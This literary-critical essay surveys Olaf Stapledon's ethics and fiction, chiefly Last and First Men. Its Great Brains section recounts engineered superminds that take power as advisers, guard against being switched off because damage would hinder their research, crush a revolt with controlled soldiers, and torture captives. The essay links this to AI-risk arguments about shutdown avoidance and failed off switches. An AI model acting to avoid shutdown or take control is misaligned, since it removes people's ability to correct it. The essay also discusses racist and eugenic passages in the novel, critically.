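# Olaf Stapledon's far-future fiction: the Great Brains, cosmic minds and his influence on longtermism

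## Stapledon's philosophy and "Last and First Men" (to 1930)

Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) was a British philosopher who became known for fiction about the far future of mind. His first novel, *Last and First Men* (1930), follows humanity for two billion years, through eighteen human species, to its extinction on Neptune. The first species, the First Men, is present-day humanity, and the narrator belongs to the eighteenth, the Last Men. He also wrote *Star Maker* (1937), in which minds join together on a cosmic scale, and *Sirius* (1944), about a dog with human intelligence. Before these novels he published a book of moral philosophy, and reading it makes the fiction much easier to follow.

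Stapledon came from Wallasey, near Liverpool, and spent several years of his childhood in Port Said, where his family had a shipping agency. He studied at Balliol College, Oxford, and then worked in the agency's Port Said office, without enthusiasm, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stapledon, Olaf*. In 1915 he joined the Friends' Ambulance Unit, a Quaker-funded service in which he worked at the front without being a soldier. He drove under fire and received the Croix de Guerre. One night that September he lay down under the Milky Way and tried to see the stars at their true distances. Matthew De Abaitua, in The MIT Press Reader's *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away* (2026), traces the novels' cosmic viewpoint to the reverie that followed.

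After the war he lectured to adult students for the Workers' Educational Association. The University of Liverpool gave him a doctorate in philosophy in 1925, for a thesis on "Meaning", and he went on teaching for its extramural department for many years.

### The ethics

In *The Need for Ethics*, an article of April 1927, Stapledon described three doubts that had been spreading since before the war. The universe might be indifferent to human desires, human ideals might be animal cravings in disguise, and the word "good" might mean nothing. He reworked the article as the opening chapter of *A Modern Theory of Ethics* (1929), where he says that the first doubt matters least, since an indifferent nature is no judge of anything. The third troubled him most. Nationalism had replaced religion where religion failed, and he thought it a poor substitute. Yet the war had also convinced him that people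 can devote themselves to something larger than their own interests, and he wanted to know whether such loyalty had any rational basis.

Stapledon's argument begins with desire. He holds that to want something is to notice a need or tendency in the world and want it fulfilled, and he rejects the view that people always pursue pleasure or their own development. We experience such a need as a claim on anyone able to serve it, regardless of who noticed it first. The claim is provisional, because needs conflict and greater ones outrank lesser ones. But Stapledon thinks that anyone who acts at all has accepted that needs are claims on us, and cannot accept this only for the needs they favour: "In awakening to allegiance to one object, we incur obligation to all." "Good" therefore means the fulfilment of whatever strives, and the moral ideal is the greatest possible fulfilment of the capacities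 of the universe.

The last step is the weak one, because a man can respond to one need and stay unmoved by another. Stapledon raises the objection that nothing in his theory explains why such a man *ought* to prefer the greater fulfilment. He answers that the objector assumes that motives come from inside the person, which is the point in dispute. He acknowledges that he ultimately relies on an intuition that needs have a claim on us.

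Stapledon holds that some kinds of fulfilment rank above others, so a human being, who can achieve more than an amoeba, has the stronger claim. He applies this to people too. In a shipwreck, he thinks it might be right to save one exceptional person rather than many others, though he doubts that anyone could be trusted to judge himself exceptional. The same principle can count against humanity. He suggests that subtler minds in other stellar systems may now be condemning our best ideals, and may be right to do so.

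For Stapledon, the highest fulfilment he knows of depends on community, because companionship, loyalty and love cannot arise in an isolated individual. He wants each person to take in the experience of others until, at the limit, every mind becomes the mind of society, even of the universe. But society's goodness comes from its members' needs and capacities, and he does not treat society as a being above them. Each member has to contribute something original. His ideal calls for only as many people as the fullest mental life requires, rather than as many as possible. He uses the word "spirit" for that life of intelligence, love and creative action, and he valued it above survival. Evolution, he says, is good only so long as it makes richer activity possible.

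In the closing chapters he describes an experience that seems to refute this theory. He calls it ecstasy, a mood in which a person admires the universe as a whole, defeats included. The familiar world appears to have an excellence that one had missed, but there is no vision of a hidden reality. A breath of fresh air or a tragic play can bring it on, but it is clearest in danger and defeat. In this mood one can accept even that "the whole enterprise of mind in the cosmos should fail". This differs from giving up because the person still cares about what is at stake and may defend it more actively than before.

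Stapledon has to explain how a universe in which all striving fails can be good if good means fulfilment. He suggests that time may not be the whole truth. Seen from outside time, striving and defeat could be parts of one finished pattern, much as the hero's ruin is part of what makes a tragedy excellent. He calls this "immensely improbable". He also considers whether ecstasy is just bodily cheerfulness projected onto the world, or a leftover of childhood cravings, and finds that neither explanation fits the experience as people have it. But he grants that his only evidence for what ecstasy seems to reveal is its own force, and he recommends suspending judgement, which makes his acceptance of an indifferent cosmos a hope rather than a conclusion.

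### Haldane and Bernal

Other writers in 1920s Britain were already imagining how humans might redesign their own species. In *Daedalus* (1924), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined children grown outside the womb and a society that selects their parents. In his essay "The Last Judgment" (1927), humanity draws power from the tides for millions of years, until the moon comes close and breaks up. Before the debris destroys life on Earth, a minority breeds a new kind of human being and settles Venus. The physicist J. D. Bernal went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), in which people give up their worn-out bodies, live on as brains in cylinders with artificial senses and limbs, and connect their brains into compound minds. These essays are early statements of what is now called transhumanism, the view that humanity should use science and technology to surpass its biological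 limits.

Stapledon's novel has a falling moon, a migration to Venus, minds that merge, and giant brains that a human species builds and houses in machinery. The overlap with Haldane and Bernal is obvious, but the evidence that Stapledon borrowed from them is thin. In his preface he thanks three Liverpool professors, P. G. H. Boswell, J. Johnstone and J. Rice, for conversation about science, and mentions neither Haldane nor Bernal. The University of Liverpool, which holds his papers, states that Haldane's speculations strongly influenced the novel and that Haldane's sister, the novelist Naomi Mitchison, was Stapledon's friend. The university is a good authority, but it cites no letter or diary entry. The only evidence for Bernal's influence is the resemblance and the fact that his book came out the year before Stapledon finished.

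### How the novel works

Stapledon had the idea for "Last and First Men" while watching seals among the breakers on the coast of Anglesey, in Wales. In his autobiography, quoted by The MIT Press Reader, he recalled it as "a sudden fantasy of man's whole future". The book has hardly any characters. Its narrator, one of the Last Men, partly controls the "docile but scarcely adequate" brain of a writer in the age of Einstein and dictates a history through him, while the writer believes he is writing fiction. Stapledon admits in the preface that he could have left this device out, but he kept it to suggest that there may be more to time than we know, and that the present human mind is a first attempt. The narrator also serves as the superior judge who was only hypothetical in Stapledon's ethics book.

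The book's time scale keeps changing. Three chapters cover roughly the first 380 years, and a fourth covers the four thousand years of the First World State. The next chapter covers about 115,000 years, and the one after that ten million. The narrator compares the method to a flight that climbs slowly at first and later dips occasionally to the rooftops. He warns that the speed is an illusion, since most of human history is made up of long ages in which very little happens.

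In the preface, Stapledon calls the book "an essay in myth creation" and insists that it is not prophecy. He deliberately chose one unhappy thread "out of the tangle of many equally valid possibilities". By myth he means a story that expresses the highest admirations a culture is capable of, often through tragedy. A myth fails if it strains belief too far, or if what it admires falls below the best that its culture can see, and he does not claim that his own succeeds. The book's practical use is to accustom readers to the thought that their civilisation may be lost for good, and that better minds might find their ideals childish.

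Still, he also wanted a future that was "not wholly impossible", so it is fair to compare the early chapters with what happened. His worst error is to make Germany the most peaceful country in Europe after its defeat. He dated the preface July 1930, and that September the Nazis became the second-largest party in the German parliament. His League of Nations grows in authority, whereas the real one was helpless by the late 1930s. He has France fight Italy and then England, with poison gas falling on London. Some details of his imagined wars are closer to later events. The Italian dictator leads his country into a disastrous campaign and dies after the populace turns on him. Russia and Germany go to war over a German book that ranks Slavs as subhuman, and the Nazis made much the same claim in their propaganda when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

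After Europe's destruction, America and China divide the world, and here Stapledon's predictions were more accurate. American goods, films and broadcasts reach everyone, including people who detest America. A single disciplined party, modelled on the Bolsheviks, runs China, and Chinese workers staff American-owned factories. But the party is the Nationalist one, and the narrator remarks that communism "was alien to China". Stapledon meant these as serious guesses about the future as well as plot. According to the University of Liverpool, he also spoke of a dominant United States, a "modified capitalism" in Russia and the vast potential of China in "Possible Futures", a lecture he gave at various times between the wars.

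In one episode from these wars, a young Chinese physicist on a headland in Devon shows forty scientists a hand-held weapon that annihilates matter, and uses it to turn the island of Lundy into a mushroom of steam and debris. (The idea of such a weapon was not new, since H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel.) The scientists vote unanimously to destroy the weapon, but when an American air fleet appears, nearly all of them beg him to use it once more. He wipes out the fleet, burns the weapon and his notes, and falls dead. The fleet had orders only to make a show of force during peace talks. America is so enraged by the loss that it kills the population of Europe with gas.

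### The First World State, from treaty to famine

World government emerges in the twenty-sixth year of a later war between America and China, when only the two governments want to keep fighting. Envoys from business and labour meet secretly on a Pacific island and agree to overthrow both governments and set up a World Finance Directorate. Then a naked islander walks out of the sea. The Chinese envoy flirts with her, the American is scandalised, and in the quarrel that follows he refuses to sign unless China adopts his religion, the worship of energy. The Chinese envoy gives way, so the treaty that unites the world also makes this religion compulsory.

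The god of this faith is called Gordelpus. The name comes from the Devon demonstration, where the English delegate muttered "Gawd 'elp us!" and some of the foreigners took it for a technical term. According to a legend that develops later, physicists still guard the dead inventor's secret of unlimited power. None of them do, but each branch of physics suspects that another has it, and nobody denies the legend. Two centuries after the founding, the World President merges science with the churches and creates a Sacred Order of Scientists. Eventually all research requires a licence, which the authorities grant only for work that promises to increase the world's activity.

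The state is a great material success. People live in towers that often reach a height of three miles or more. They work six hours a day or less, fly their own aeroplanes and no longer fear cancer or tuberculosis. Nearly all the progress comes in the first thousand of the state's four thousand years. Oil runs out in under three centuries, and civilisation then depends on Antarctic coal, with some help from wind, water and volcanic heat. The Order forbids tidal power because the tides are sacred, which looks like a joke at Haldane's expense, though there is no proof. Flying has become the main act of worship and uses more power than all productive industry combined.

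Then the coal runs out. The narrator observes that the sane policy would be to stop the ritual flights. Instead the flying aristocracy demands the secret of divine power, and the scientists, who have nothing to reveal, stall. They declare the shortage a test of faith and call for more flying. The authorities shut down luxury trades, cut vital services to the minimum and send the unemployed to work the land by hand. When hungry workers protest, the scientists stage miracles, blowing up one deputation and gassing striking farmers in China. They secretly search the old literature for the lost weapon, but they are following a false trail that an English physicist deliberately laid thousands of years earlier. When the President of the Physical Society proposes to halve the flights, a prominent Jew publicly points out the implication that there has never been any secret. Revolt turns into civil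 war, the American government releases microbes that destroy the mind, and the plague spreads to every continent.

A fuel shortage sets off the collapse, but Stapledon blames a society that has trained itself not to ask questions. More than four thousand years earlier, the League of Nations had rationed the world's oil and coal, the wisest thing it ever did. But the rationing delayed the shortage until people were too dull to cope with it.

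The survivors are mostly farmers, from a culture that had left farming to people it considered sluggish. Disease has damaged their minds, the species is ageing physically, and their ancestors have used up the coal, the oil and nearly all the accessible metal. Civilisation takes a hundred thousand years to return, this time in Patagonia, and ends by damaging the planet so badly that a dark age of another ten million years follows. Philosophers now use the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. By that definition the fall of the First World State is a near miss, because intelligence eventually recovers, though nobody living in the first fifty thousand years after the fall could have known that it would.

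### Race and nation

Stapledon explains much of the early history through national character. His English are cautious, his French vain, his Germans romantic and his Americans adolescent. In the preface he asks American readers to forgive him for imagining that "the cruder sort of Americanism" defeats the best in American culture. He apologizes to no one else, though the pages on race most need an apology. Under the First World State, Black people are a caste both sacred and outcast. Their dancing culminates in a yearly "Sacred Lynching", in which a Black man rapes and kills a white woman before a crowd and then flees a mob.

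This can arguably be read as satire. The narrator traces the cult to white guilt over slavery, and lynching was a real American practice in 1930. The book portrays all nations unfavorably. The president of the scientists in Devon is a West African, and the woman who becomes the symbol of world unity has ancestors of every race. The narrator also says outright that the division between tribalists and cosmopolitans matters more than any division between nations.

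That defence does not cover what the narrator asserts in his own voice. He calls Black dancing "sexual and primitive". He says that the Jews had cornered the world's intelligence and used it for their own tribe, so that there was "some excuse for the universal hate" against them. He also reports with evident approval that the West at its height sterilised the "subnormal". These are the prejudices of an educated Englishman of 1930, but the narrator lives two billion years in the future and is supposed to be the wisest mind in the book. Nothing in the text indicates that he is wrong.

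### The Martians

The Second Men, a healthier and far more generous species, are planning to redesign human nature when Martians drift down onto the mountains of Asia as green cloudlets. Each cloudlet consists of a vast number of free-floating particles, smaller than bacteria, that coordinate by something like radio. It has a mind of its own but can also wake up as the mind of the entire Martian race. This is a group mind, a single consciousness formed by many linked individuals, and Stapledon deliberately makes it a poor one that merely pools what its members already think. Because the members are nearly identical, they have little to teach one another, and they give their loyalty to something that exceeds them "only in mere bulk". By the standards of the ethics book, their union lacks the diversity that would make it worthwhile.

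The ancestors of the surviving Martian race exterminated all the others and, to quiet their consciences, persuaded themselves that their own superior radiation was the measure of worth. This led easily to the belief that anything insensitive to radiation has no experience at all. On Earth the Martians find upright animals that die when pulled apart and do not respond to radio, and they mistakenly conclude that these animals are unconscious. Since the air is full of crude radio signals, they look for the mind that sends them. They decide that it belongs to the wireless stations, and that human beings are the cattle that tend the transmitters.

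The Second Men do little better. They take the clouds first for a freak of physics, then perhaps for swarms of bacteria. The Martians revere rigid things, diamonds above all, and are so shocked to find one on a mayor's chest that they launch a crusade to rescue the rest. When climbers later find the stones arranged in glittering rows on the mountaintops, the humans accept that the clouds must be conscious, and judge their intelligence to be about that of a jackdaw.

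Humans and Martians each have a test for consciousness that amounts to checking whether the other side is built like their own. Martian raids continue for fifty thousand years, and human envoys get nowhere because the Martians regard them as livestock. When Martians finally settle on Earth, some of them, thinking privately, realise that humans have minds and that their own revered public mind is little more than their lowest common denominator. The public mind of the home planet destroys the colony in response. This happens several times over the next three hundred thousand years, and the war eventually ruins both worlds.

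### The Last Men

Many species later, after the giant brains have ruled and humanity has lost Earth and then Venus, the Last Men live on Neptune. They fit Stapledon's ethical ideal, as sharply different individuals who can also wake together as the single mind of their race. Then they learn that the sun is about to destroy them and that no refuge is within reach. They set out to scatter artificial seeds of life among the stars, tiny enough for the sun's radiation to carry, hoping that a few will land somewhere hospitable and evolve. The Martians had crossed to Earth in much the same way, as specks driven by sunlight. At the start of the book, the narrator calls this final enterprise "both repugnant and desperate".

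Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists usually think extinction is bad because it prevents everything that would otherwise have followed. Stapledon partly agrees, because on his theory an unfulfilled capacity is a loss. That gives the Last Men reason enough to scatter the seed. But he denies that the worth of what humanity has already been depends on what comes next. In the final pages, the youngest of the Last Men compares humanity to a piece of music, "this brief music that is man", whose value is not reduced by its ending.

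This could make extinction seem too easy to bear, but Stapledon had argued in his ethics book that ecstasy leaves people more active in defence of what they love. The Last Men fit that account, since they keep working on the seed after making their peace with dying. A harder problem is that the comfort of the ending depends on the universe having the kind of excellence that ecstasy seems to reveal, and Stapledon had advised his readers a year earlier to remain agnostic about whether it does.

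## The Great Brains and the species they designed

Humanity first sets out to replace itself about midway through "Last and First Men", long after the Martian wars. The Third Men, who begin the attempt, are small, short-lived, six-fingered people whose main interest is living things. They learn to manipulate heredity in germ cells and use the skill mainly for what Stapledon calls "plastic vital art", breeding new animals, plants and microbes, which they exhibit at monthly shows before a jury of priests.

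Most of these artists follow a religious canon, which holds that each creature should have a harmonious nature and that none should thrive by destroying a higher one. A minority prefer to make monsters, such as a bird that flies faster than any other but can neither breed nor feed itself, so its makers have to keep it alive artificially. The Great Brains later come from the same approach, applied to intelligence instead of speed.

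When the Third Men set out to redesign themselves, they disagree about the goal. The orthodox want to improve body and mind without changing their basic design. A second party wants to breed mediums who can take advice from the next world, and the orthodox agree to add this to their programme. A third party argues that machines already outclass the human hand but that nothing will ever outclass the brain. They would therefore leave every possible bodily function to machinery and breed for intelligence alone. They plan from the beginning to hand over power to the being they create. Once they have it, they say, they can "safely surrender to him the control of all human affairs", but they never explain what would make this safe.

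The ruling caste objects that a human being is an animal whose whole nature needs developing, and that this creature would be hopelessly lopsided. The narrator suspects the rulers of fearing for their own authority, but he finds their arguments convincing, and most people agree with them. A few of the rulers secretly go ahead anyway. When they later try to win the world over, they cause centuries of intermittent religious war. Eventually the brain-builders and the medium-breeders settle in different regions as something like two nations.

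### From adviser to autocrat

The builders fail for several thousand years, which Stapledon passes over with a mention of "innumerable tragic abortions". Then they produce a brain twelve feet across, with a vestigial body on its underside and full-sized arms anchored in the masonry of its house. An electric pump replaces the heart, and a chemical factory replaces the digestive organs. The builders had hoped to eliminate pain but failed. The child, as the narrator hesitantly calls him, lives for four years, but in his second year he begins to suffer severely and lose his mind.

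Four centuries later a different layout succeeds. The builders put up a round concrete turret forty feet across and induce the growing brain cells to spread into thousands of pigeon-holes, with passages between them. After eight years the brain fills the turret and has the mind of a newborn. He needs almost fifty years to reach a bright adolescent's level. After ten more, he has learned everything the Third Men can teach him and sees that much of it is foolish.

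The Great Brain is enormously curious and delights in making things. He has no tenderness, anger or sexual desire, and instead of fear he has only a "cold caution" about anything that might damage him or interrupt his research. The scholars whose job is to answer his questions soon become clerks and errand-boys, often unable to understand their own errands. They hide this from the public, and the mystery raises their prestige.

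The Great Brain ignores society at first, then finds that he enjoys solving its problems. People increasingly ask for his advice, and he becomes autocrat without fighting anyone. In some respects he rules well, because he wants healthy and harmonious servants. He has no sympathy with them, but he works out an accurate theory of their behaviour and handles them as a good trainer handles animals. He despises their religion of life but learns to use it. When he experiments on animals without the usual pain relief, he assures people that he is working to improve every species, and the sight awakens their own long-suppressed cruelty.

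After about three thousand years, the first Great Brain decides that deeper research requires colleagues. He orders new turrets, sends each a cell from his own vestigial body, and has his servants rebuild him on a larger plan. He also breeds Martian particles into every brain cell so that the brains can communicate by radio. The Fourth Men now consist of about ten thousand brains, housed on mountain tops, on the ocean floor and deep underground. The Third Men farm and manufacture for them, having sunk into this position so gradually that they did not notice.

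### The revolt

The Great Brains make steady discoveries for another three thousand years, and then progress slows. They can still fill in details, but they cannot find new lines of enquiry, and they begin to feel that "though in a manner they knew almost everything, they really knew nothing". They cannot turn to friends or music for relief, as a person might, because they value only the process of understanding. As they watch their servants walk about and make love, they become jealous without admitting it and govern less fairly.

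The Great Brains' remedy is to multiply their number a thousandfold and devote the whole planet's resources to research. The Third Men would once have accepted harder lives for this, but their devotion has faded. They reach their breaking point when the brains order the slaughter of all useless animals and reserve vital art for themselves, taking away the two things the Third Men care about most.

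The rebels plan to kill most of the brains by cutting a few cables, because the pumps that supply the turrets with blood run on electricity from underground stations. The other brains depend on deliveries of food. But the attendants, who are best placed to cut the cables, have spent their lives proudly serving the brains and will not do it. The farmers can only withhold food, which is slower. The brains arm the loyal servants, the fighting leaves too few workers in the fields, and some of the brains starve. Hungry servants begin to change sides, and the rebels expect to win.

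They lose because of the mediums. That project had produced a hereditary caste of dull, extremely suggestible people who became intelligent under suggestion but could not criticise what they were told. Their own theocracy collapsed after taking political advice from them, and the surviving stock looked harmless. The brains have secretly bred from it for centuries, adding Martian particles, to produce soldiers whose wills they can control from a distance. Within months this army destroys all the other Third Men, including the loyal servants who helped create it, except for some captives kept for experiments. Nearly all the animals are destroyed within a few years.

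The brains control the whole Earth but are no nearer to understanding it. They decide that they need a new kind of brain tissue and spend thousands of years torturing the captives to find out how to make it. They keep some alive with their brains spread out on laboratory tables, and raise others in perfect health in order to break them with a contrived tragedy. The experiments produce only varieties of insanity. But by watching their victims, the brains gradually learn that the Third Men value love, art and bodily life with the same conviction that the brains feel about knowledge, and that clear thinking does not remove these preferences. The brains conclude that their worst defect is "the limitation of their insight into values". It comes from having too little body and too little of the lower brain, and they cannot repair it in themselves.

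The Great Brains' goal is still complete knowledge. They reason that this requires a more broadly based mind than theirs, that they can attain it vicariously by designing such a mind, and that refusing to do so would be irrational. Although the change resembles a moral conversion, they do not start to care about people, and they see other people's values only as useful to their goal.

### The Fifth Men

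The brains spend centuries on specifications before they try to produce anyone. They choose a normal human body, more than twice the height of ours, with as large a brain as it can comfortably carry. The new people will feel anger, fear, tenderness and sexual passion, but never uncontrollably, and their strongest group loyalty will be to the community of all minds. They will have telepathy, but in a form weak enough that no individual becomes a "mere resonator of the herd", as the Martians had. They will live about three thousand years, and their hearts will stop at the first serious sign of decay. The brains, who do not age, argue over whether to make the species mortal. They decide to do so because they intend it to be transitional and do not want it to mistake itself for "life's final expression".

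The narrator compares the achievement to a blind race inventing eyes after studying physics. The brains' experiments fail for thousands of years, and at one point the brains attack each other with microbes and armies. Finally they grow a male and a female from a single fertilised egg, and the Fifth Men descend from this pair.

In one long sentence, Stapledon describes how the brains first foster the Fifth Men, then fail to understand them, try to rule them, and go to war with them. The Fifth Men wipe out the soldiers the brains control, and the brains starve or are blown to pieces. The Third Men had earlier tried to starve the brains and narrowly failed. The surviving Fifth Men fall back into barbarism and have to rebuild civilisation from its foundations, so the Great Brains never gain the knowledge for which they made the Fifth Men.

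The Fifth Men eventually number ten billion, and for millions of years automatic machinery leaves them free to spend their time on art, science and philosophy. Stapledon specifies that their telepathy does not create a group mind. Each person can shut the others out and gains from their variety. They also choose to spend years at a time in a wilderness, living with flint weapons among dangerous animals that they bred to replace those their makers destroyed.

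Of the Great Brains' precautions, the built-in limit on lifespan lasts only until the Fifth Men have the science to change it, but the temperament that makes them wary of immortality endures. According to Stapledon, they later discover how to live for ever and decline, believing that immortality would ruin them spiritually, though they do lengthen the lives of later generations to fifty thousand years. That temperament does not make them safe. In a dispute about whether past events still exist, the orthodox party stops communicating with its opponents and plans to destroy them, and only a late return of common sense stops the attack.

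### The natives of Venus

The moon then begins to approach the Earth, and the Fifth Men must leave. They could redesign themselves to suit another planet, but they fear losing their balanced nature and choose to alter Venus instead. They build stations that split the ocean into hydrogen and oxygen. When something starts blowing up the stations, they discover creatures the size of swordfish living in the ocean. These creatures live on radioactive atoms, build cities and have some kind of language.

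The Fifth Men try to negotiate with the natives but fail. They recognise that they are doing what the Martians once did to humanity. But they reason that humanity will die if it stays, and that the natives appear to be mentally inferior. They admit that the natives might be too far above them for their superiority to show, but reply that one could say the same of jellyfish. The natives are also running short of radioactive matter and will die out eventually. The settlers still hope to share the planet, until they find that oxygen dissolving into the sea is slowly burning the natives' tissues. They decide to "put them out of their misery" and send submarines to kill everything native to the ocean.

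The argument from mercy is the weakest of these, since the Fifth Men are causing the misery and have decided not to stop. The argument from necessity is much better. But the judgement that the natives are inferior rests on little evidence, because the Fifth Men have found the natives' mental life almost entirely unintelligible. The judgement also follows Stapledon's own ethics, in which a being capable of more has the stronger claim. It shows a danger in that principle, because the Fifth Men both do the ranking and stand to gain from it.

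The killing leaves the Fifth Men with lasting guilt and a kind of exaltation. When exalted, they call the deed "terrible, but right" and say that they had come almost to love the natives while destroying them. The narrator calls the guilt "unreasoning", which suggests that he thinks the killing was justified. The Great Brains had felt nothing when they exterminated the animals of Earth, and they had no such emergency to justify it. The Fifth Men strongly condemn their makers for that slaughter and are plainly better people, though this does not save the natives.

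The Fifth Men also fail to save the nature they were trying to protect. A digestive disease spreads on Venus, and the Martian particles that give them telepathy begin to multiply like a cancer in their nerves. Guilt over the natives adds to their loss of confidence, and they become less intelligent with each generation.

### Good's "intelligence explosion"

Superintelligence now usually means a machine mind that far surpasses human beings in nearly all intellectual work. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with first stating clearly, in 1965, what might follow from building one. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than us at every intellectual activity could design a better machine. That machine could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left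 human intelligence far behind.

Stapledon had part of this idea thirty-five years earlier. The first Great Brain surpasses his makers, rebuilds himself and produces improved versions. But *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) documents similar ideas in earlier works. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors in machines, and S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929) has machines that design their offspring. The giant brain was not new either. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Brain in a Box* lists a French novel of 1908 with a "Great Brain" on Mars. There is no sign that Stapledon knew any of these works, and he adds a detailed account of how such a mind gains power and what it then lacks.

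Readers were comparing the Great Brains with AI by 2001. When a member of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, speculated that Great Brains might try to take over the world if they arrived before "ultra-smart AI", Jim Fehlinger (2001) replied that Stapledon's did exactly that, and quoted the revolt. Iren Boyarkina (2025) makes the comparison at greater length in *Posthumanism and Transhumanism in Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*, reading the Fourth Men as a dead end of assisted evolution and a warning against thinking that a mind without feelings would make better decisions. This is persuasive, although "dead end" is too harsh for a species that designs one of the most admirable species in the book. Boyarkina also suggests that Stapledon was responding to the calculating machines of the 1920s, but offers no evidence. The text itself points to biology, and Boyarkina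 mentions, but doesn't quote, diary entries that hint at the influence of Haldane and Bernal.

The most interesting resemblance to advanced AI is in how the brains respond to the threat of being switched off. The first brain has no instinct of self-preservation. He protects himself because damage would hinder his research. People who worry about advanced AI similarly argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal afterwards. The story also suggests why an off switch might fail even when everybody knows where it is. The people within reach of the cables are the most attached to the brains, and the rest have come to depend on a state that the brains run.

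The handover of power also has modern parallels. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the hope that a superintelligent system could deal with dangers that humans can't. The Third Men begin with much the same hope, and they keep giving the brain more authority because for a long time he does solve their problems.

The most obvious difference is that the Great Brains are living human tissue. They need food and decades of growth, so their supremacy is fragile. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, attributes part of the risk to whichever agent first gains a decisive cognitive lead. Stapledon's brains hold such a lead for thousands of years, yet they also need an army and come close to losing to farmers.

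The Great Brains also move extremely slowly. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) suggests that artificial general intelligence might become dangerous orders of magnitude faster than biological intelligence did. J. R. Molloy (2001) quotes a contributor to the Extropians thread who said that the machines in Hans Moravec's books on robotics would have supplanted humanity "in a snap". A slower transition gives people more time to correct mistakes, but it is not necessarily safer. The Third Men had six thousand years, and each generation grew up with slightly less independence than the last and thought this was normal.

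For Good's argument, the most important difference is that Stapledon's explosion stalls. The brains cannot overcome their own limits because, Stapledon explains, they are blind to value. This holds back their physics because, as the Fifth Men later discover, the basic relations of the physical universe are of the same kind as the basic principles of art, so a mind with no feeling for art would miss part of the science. If our universe is different, a mind could keep improving while indifferent to everything people love, and the Great Brains in such a universe would have had no reason to create anyone else.

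One member of the Extropians list, quoted by Fehlinger, complained that only a "species bigot" would assume that the human mixture of emotion and logic is superior. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence* raises a related suspicion, that people imagine superminds as cold out of sour grapes. Stapledon has a partial defence, because the brains fail by their own standard, the pursuit of knowledge, before they learn to respect anyone else's. But he invented their failure, so the story can illustrate a limit to pure intellect without giving much evidence for one.

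### Does the book endorse eugenics?

Boyarkina argues that Stapledon thought utopia impossible for the present human species, because no law or schooling could remove its defects, and that he therefore relied on "assisted evolution", or eugenics. Support for eugenics was respectable in 1930. Bostrom notes that many left-leaning progressives feared that medicine and welfare were damaging the human stock. American states forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and the Nazi murders eventually discredited the movement. The biologist Julian Huxley, whom The MIT Press Reader describes as a eugenicist, wrote to praise the novel's "blend of imagination and scientific plausibility".

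Much in these chapters supports the charge. The Third Men's rulers assign everyone a place in society by heredity, and the narrator reports that the system was mostly benevolent and caused little friction. He says that people accepted it because biology had established their abilities "beyond dispute", and he does not question whether biology could do this. He also approves elsewhere of sterilising the "subnormal", and together these passages are hard to read as satire.

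Yet the story of the Great Brains is a poor advertisement for eugenics. Their makers begin with a plausible idea of what is best in humanity, breed for it, and produce a child in agony, then a tyrant, and finally the near-extinction of their own species. Those who breed mediums produce people who cannot resist an order. Even the Fifth Men, the great success, emerge only after thousands of years of failure and through the torture of prisoners.

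Stapledon condemns the bad design in all this. The rulers who oppose the super-brain say that it will be inharmonious, and they turn out to be right, but they never object that nobody is entitled to make such a being or to decide what others are for. Stapledon had little reason to raise that objection, because his ethics ranked some capacities above others. The narrator calls the Fifth Men "glorious", and in these chapters he never asks whether creating them justified the captives' suffering.

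## Created minds and cosmic minds in the later work (1932–1950)

### "Last Men in London" and "Odd John"

The Fifth Men judged the natives of Venus inferior and killed them to take their planet. In the 1930s Stapledon returned to the same problem in a story where ordinary humans are the inferior species.

In Stapledon's "Last Men in London" (1932), one of the Last Men enters the mind of Paul, a young Englishman, and lives through the First World War with him. The book has little plot and draws on Stapledon's own ambulance service. Ewing, in *Last Men in London by Olaf Stapledon*, notes that the narrator breaks off for two long chapters on the causes of the war, which he traces to our ape ancestry rather than to imperial politics. Paul later becomes a teacher. One of his pupils, a misshapen boy nicknamed Humpty, has a superhuman mind and plans to found a new species, but dies before he can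 begin.

The hero of "Odd John" (1935) carries out a similar plan. John Wainwright learns to talk at four and to walk at six. He makes money from inventions, finds others like himself by telepathy, and leads them to an island in the South Pacific. He kills several people, the first a policeman who catches him burgling a house. Later he rescues shipwreck survivors, then kills them for fear that they will talk. The colonists also kill the islanders to take the island.

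John has a theory that justifies this. He thinks it wrong to kill beings of one's own mental order, but believes that ordinary humans stand to him as wolves and tigers stand to us. This theory is close to Stapledon's own ranking of higher and lower beings. John also tells the narrator that he has no interest in rescuing mankind from its troubles, and the narrator is too devoted to him to argue much. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is harsher, describing the colony's eugenic experiments on ordinary people as "proto-Nazi" and saying that they spoil any claim to a higher state.

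When the great powers discover the island, the colonists turn back several expeditions with mental attacks, then blow up the island and themselves rather than go on fighting. The superior minds in this novel owe ordinary people almost nothing, not even safety, but they stop short of conquering them to survive. Stapledon subtitled the book "A Story Between Jest and Earnest", and it is hard to tell how much of John's theory he accepted.

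### "Star Maker": from the Other Earth to the cosmic mind

In the mid-1930s Stapledon drafted a history of the nebulae, the gas clouds from which galaxies form, in which an uncaring God thwarts all their striving. He put the draft aside, and it came out in 1976 as "Nebula Maker". He kept the nebulae in one chapter of *Star Maker* (1937) as huge, simple, religious creatures. They signal to one another by gravity and pulses of light, and a message takes millions of years to arrive. They long for union, but the expansion of space carries them apart, and then they fall ill because stars are condensing out of their bodies.

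Stapledon dated the preface to "Star Maker" March 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, and he expected readers to call the book a distraction from the fight against fascism. He answered that somebody had to keep up the "self-critical self-consciousness of the human species" while others fought. He also credited Bernal's "The World, the Flesh and the Devil" for some ideas about artificial planets, which is much firmer evidence of a debt to Bernal than anything in "Last and First Men".

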